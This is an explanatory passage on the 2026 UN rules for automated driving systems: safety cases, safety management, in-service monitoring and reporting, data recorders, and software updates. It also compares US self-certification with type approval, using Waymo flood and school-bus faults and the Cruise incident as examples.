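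Assessors could also check a company's stated confidence over time. A company that claims 99% for every release should be wrong about once in 100 releases, and the release behind the school bus violations would count as one of those errors.

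## The UN regulation of 2026: monitoring written into law

Companies rarely state how confident they are that a software update did no harm, but a regulator can require them to justify that claim. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. The January draft contained no quantitative performance requirements, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), so it had no equivalent of RAND's 275 million miles. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs, a catalogue of UN vehicle documents, show that the drafters rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service than on tests with a pass mark.

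### Two treaties and two dates

The Forum passed the same technical requirements in two forms because its members belong to two treaties. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide by the security company AUTOCRYPT, describes both forms.

| | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the rules | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 |
| Who checks the car | An authority approves each vehicle type before sale, and other members accept the approval | Each country decides, and may let manufacturers certify their own cars |
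| Members include | EU countries, Britain, Japan | United States, Canada, China |
| Legal force | Binding on members that apply it, once in force | None until a country puts it into national law |

Regulation 185 should enter into force on 30 January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the members of the 1958 Agreement on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will be adopted and take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object in that time. Some reports gave January 2027 as the date for the rules, but others gave a date about a month after the vote, which is wrong for Regulation 185.

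GTR 26 has no such waiting period because the vote itself established the regulation, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). Members of the 1998 Agreement must then start the process of adopting all or part of it into their own law. A country that finds it cannot do so must tell the Forum why in writing.

### What a manufacturer has to do

The text that went to the vote covers passenger and goods vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the main requirements as a safety management system, testing in several settings, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. A data recorder supports the monitoring and reporting.

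A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find hazards, assign responsibility for them and check the fixes. Under Regulation 185, an assessor verifies the company's safety policy, which must state its principles, acknowledge the risks of the work, show who is responsible for safety and explain how the company involves its staff. An assessor auditing Waymo might ask how the August 2025 release that sent cars past stopped school buses got through the company's review, and who could have stopped it. The audit covers how the company is run, and a well-run company can still build a car that mishandles some situations.

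Test evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and public roads. Two weeks before the vote, drafters proposed that manufacturers document what each simulator covers and its limits, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The authority can also run its own confirmatory tests. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs would allow these tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or outside it. An assessor could then check whether a car designed for dry roads detects that a road is flooded.

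Once cars are in service, the manufacturer must promptly notify the authority of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and report periodically on broader trends. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) welcomed this scheme in its comments to NHTSA on the draft. Under guidance proposed in May and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the company would analyse every occurrence, but not every analysis would be expected to lead to a correction. That is sensible, since one mattress falling off a lorry may not require a software change. It also means that the company makes the first decision about what needs correcting.

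The recorder stores data about the driving system around safety-related events. A May amendment to the draft set the period covered by images at seven seconds before and after an event, GlobalAutoRegs reports. If Cruise's robotaxi had carried such a recorder and the impact had counted as the event, the images would have shown the Nissan hitting the pedestrian and all but the last 1.8 seconds of the dragging. Outsiders need to be able to read the data because companies may not disclose everything, as California accused Cruise of doing with the dragging. Drafting papers in GlobalAutoRegs require a retrieval interface that follows a publicly available standard.

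### A safety case for a flooded road

A safety case has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". It breaks that claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence or an assumption. The example below is about floods and uses invented numbers.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Floods do not expose the car's passengers to unreasonable risk. |
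| Argument | A flood endangers passengers if the car enters deep water. The car detects water and stops before any that it cannot cross, so it does not enter. |
| Evidence | In 500 simulated floods and 40 runs at a track with a water basin, the car stopped every time. |
| Assumption | The car also stops before impassable water in service, on every road in its domain. |

Even if the 540 runs fairly represented real floods, RAND's formula for a test without failures would give 95% confidence only that the car fails to stop less than once in 180 encounters. If engineers ran all the tests at 25 mph, they learned little about how the car handles floods on faster roads, where Waymo's flood defect appeared.

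Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover. It uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to one claim in the safety case. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the company has to treat that claim as unsupported, even if there has been no crash.

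For the flood assumption, one indicator could be the number of cars that enter water deeper than 15 centimetres, with a threshold of zero. The first Waymo that got stuck in floodwater in San Antonio would probably have pushed the count above zero before the flood of 20 April carried another car into Salado Creek.

A second indicator could give warning before any car enters the water. A car at 40 mph that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 49 metres to stop. The company can count how often a car has recognised impassable water but is still not braking 49 metres away from it. The count would include cars that drove on and came to no harm because the water turned out to be shallow.

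Such indicators reveal a fault much sooner than deaths do. Suppose a fleet meets impassable water 200 times a year and fails to stop one time in 50, and one in 100 of those failures kills someone. The fleet would average four failures a year and one death every 25 years.

However, an indicator can miss the same things the car misses. If the perception software mistakes a flood for wet tarmac, the count of recognised floods stays at zero. The company needs a second source, such as towing records, reports from remote staff or a sensor that detects water at the wheels. In Austin, cameras on the school buses were that second source.

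A list of resources proposed for the UN guidance, also in GlobalAutoRegs, includes several publications on safety performance indicators but not UL 4600. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a more general version to UN experts. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports a test of two measures on an American collection of recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous 88% of the time, and time to collision did so 83%.

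Such measures are easy to compare between companies. But they are not tied to any assumption, and on an empty flooded road there is no vehicle ahead to measure. The UN's work list for the next phase includes "leading" metrics, which count precursors of crashes, such as near misses.

### Miles, unforeseen scenarios and updates

Miles driven can count as evidence under the UN rules, but no particular number is necessary or sufficient. Guidance proposed in July leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the idea of a competent and careful driver. They may compare their cars with data on human drivers, compare their cars' behaviour with what a competent and careful driver ought to do, or combine approaches. The guidance does not treat any of these options as better by default.

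Waymo could therefore submit its record over 271 million miles, but because Waymo compares that record with the average driver, it would also have to submit its simulated comparison with an attentive driver. A newcomer with no driverless miles could still apply, but would have to rely on simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

Unforeseen scenarios are harder to cover in an approval, because a manufacturer cannot submit evidence about a situation that nobody has imagined. AUTOCRYPT's guide gives the safety goal as preventing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" deaths and injuries. A manufacturer can still explain how the car responds when something goes wrong. Under the changes proposed in June, it would describe its provisions for graceful degradation, such as fallback operation, redundancy, the use of diverse systems or the removal of functions.

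A hazard unknown to one company is often familiar to someone else. In April, SAE proposed that assessors be allowed to name scenarios missing from a manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September, the UN working party on automated vehicles set up a task force on exchanging information about scenarios (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). If companies or authorities share what they find, a flood that one company had not anticipated could become a test for all the others. In the terms of ISO 21448, the scenario would move from unknown to known for the whole industry at once.

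Remote support is another gap. Britain has suggested that the next phase consider how a car must perform when expected help does not arrive, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout.

An approval covers a vehicle type as the authority assessed it. Under the UN system, a manufacturer that changes something the approval depended on must tell the authority, which can extend the approval or require new tests. UN Regulation No. 156 separately requires manufacturers to have an audited process for software updates, including a way to identify which updates affect an approval.

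For learned software, it is hard to decide which updates those are. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN's group on artificial intelligence has treated a retrained model as a new version that needs fresh validation and assessment. In October the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages its data, training, testing and changes, so that authorities need not re-approve each updated model. The Dutch proposal suits a company that releases software every week. But in experiments by Li and colleagues, retraining broke about as many scenarios as it repaired, which favours the UN group's stricter view, at least for updates that retrain the planner.

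A reasonable compromise might be to let a company narrow its operational design domain without permission, since that doesn't change the driving software, but require a new assessment when it retrains the software or widens the domain. The question remains open, because "system updates and thresholds" are also on the list for the next phase.

### Approval with monitoring, or certification with recalls

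American manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, which do not test how well an automated system drives. NHTSA steps in afterwards, investigating defects and overseeing recalls. The two models would handle the flood and school bus faults differently.

Under the UN model, Waymo would have had to submit its safety case before the cars carried passengers. Fast roads and heavy rain are both easy to think of, so an assessor who read the argument about floods might have asked for tests on faster roads and found the flood defect. This review would probably have missed the school bus fault, because a later update introduced it. An assessor could have prevented that fault only by examining the update and thinking of school buses while doing so.

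The American model depends on somebody noticing a fault once the car is in service. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA within five days and other crashes of automated cars monthly. These rules don't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. UN experts have been working on guidance about reporting when a car fails to reach a safe state, even without a collision. The UN model seems clearly better on this point, provided the manufacturer recognises that the failure happened.

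The American model allows faster fixes. Waymo finished installing its school bus hotfix 18 days after deciding on it, without asking for permission. If an authority had needed four weeks to assess the change first, and Waymo had kept driving, the Austin rate of 1.5 violations a week suggests there would have been about six more violations. The faulty August release would also have needed an assessment, which might have caught the fault or only delayed the release by the same four weeks.

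The two models can overlap, since countries with type approval also have recalls. A regulator could also allow urgent repairs immediately and assess them afterwards, if the company keeps its cars away from the hazard in the meantime.

### Washington, Brussels and Beijing since the vote

The American delegate said in January that the United States was proud of the work, and NHTSA published the draft for public comment. The agency has not yet turned the rules into a federal standard. Instead, on 31 July 2026 it began updating its voluntary guidance, and it will take comments until 31 July 2027. The updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases, safety management systems, remote assistance, work zones and behaviour after a crash. Companies can legally ignore voluntary guidance, so self-certification continues for now.

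The European Union already had type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Its 2022 regulation requires an audited safety management system, detailed documentation from the manufacturer and reports from cars in use. The UN rules therefore change less in Europe than in countries that had no such rules. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the 2022 regulation in March, and in October the Commission submitted further amendments on safety management and in-service monitoring.

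China moved fastest towards binding law. On 30 July it published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's delegate had said in January that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. Under one of these, if the user of a Level 3 car does not take over when asked, the car must be able to change lanes on its way to a minimal risk condition, so that it need not stop in traffic. The Cruise car dragged the pedestrian during a manoeuvre with the same purpose.

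### Who checks the manufacturer

Consumer Reports supports safety cases but warns NHTSA that without independent assessment they could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The company that wants to sell the car chooses the evidence, writes the argument and later reports the occurrences. Consumer Reports wants independent experts to verify the claims, and it wants reports to include whether a car was outside its domain, whether remote staff were involved and how many miles the fleet drove.

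The UN regulation provides for audits and confirmatory tests, and lets the authority refuse approval. These measures go well beyond what NHTSA can demand before a car goes on sale. They work best for hazards an assessor thinks of, and do little to reveal an occurrence the manufacturer has overlooked or concealed.

Authorities also need people who can judge simulators and neural networks. If ten companies each released software monthly, and each release took two assessors two weeks, the work would take 480 assessor-weeks a year, or about 11 full-time specialists. Weekly releases would require about 46 specialists.

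Mutual recognition spreads this work, because one country's approval counts in the others, but it also lets a manufacturer apply to the least demanding authority. The draft set competence requirements for approval authorities. In response to a question from Switzerland, Britain explained that these applied only to the authority granting an approval, not to countries that accept it. The Forum has since set up workshops, which run until November 2028, to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

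The third criticism concerns the wording. "Unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold, and Consumer Reports wants objective criteria for equivalence with a careful human driver. The regulators' guidance instead requires manufacturers to explain and justify their own method. In its comments, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supported performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

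A fixed crash rate would be clearer than the flexible wording, but new entrants could not demonstrate it before launch, for the reasons Kalra and Paddock gave, and a company could meet it by driving only on easy roads. The flexible wording avoids both problems, but two authorities may judge the same safety case differently. Publishing their decisions would help, because companies and critics could see what counted as reasonable.

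Britain has also found requirements in Regulation 185 with no way to assess them, and assessments with no matching requirement. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology. The group responsible for amending the rules holds its first meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its proposals are due by January 2029.
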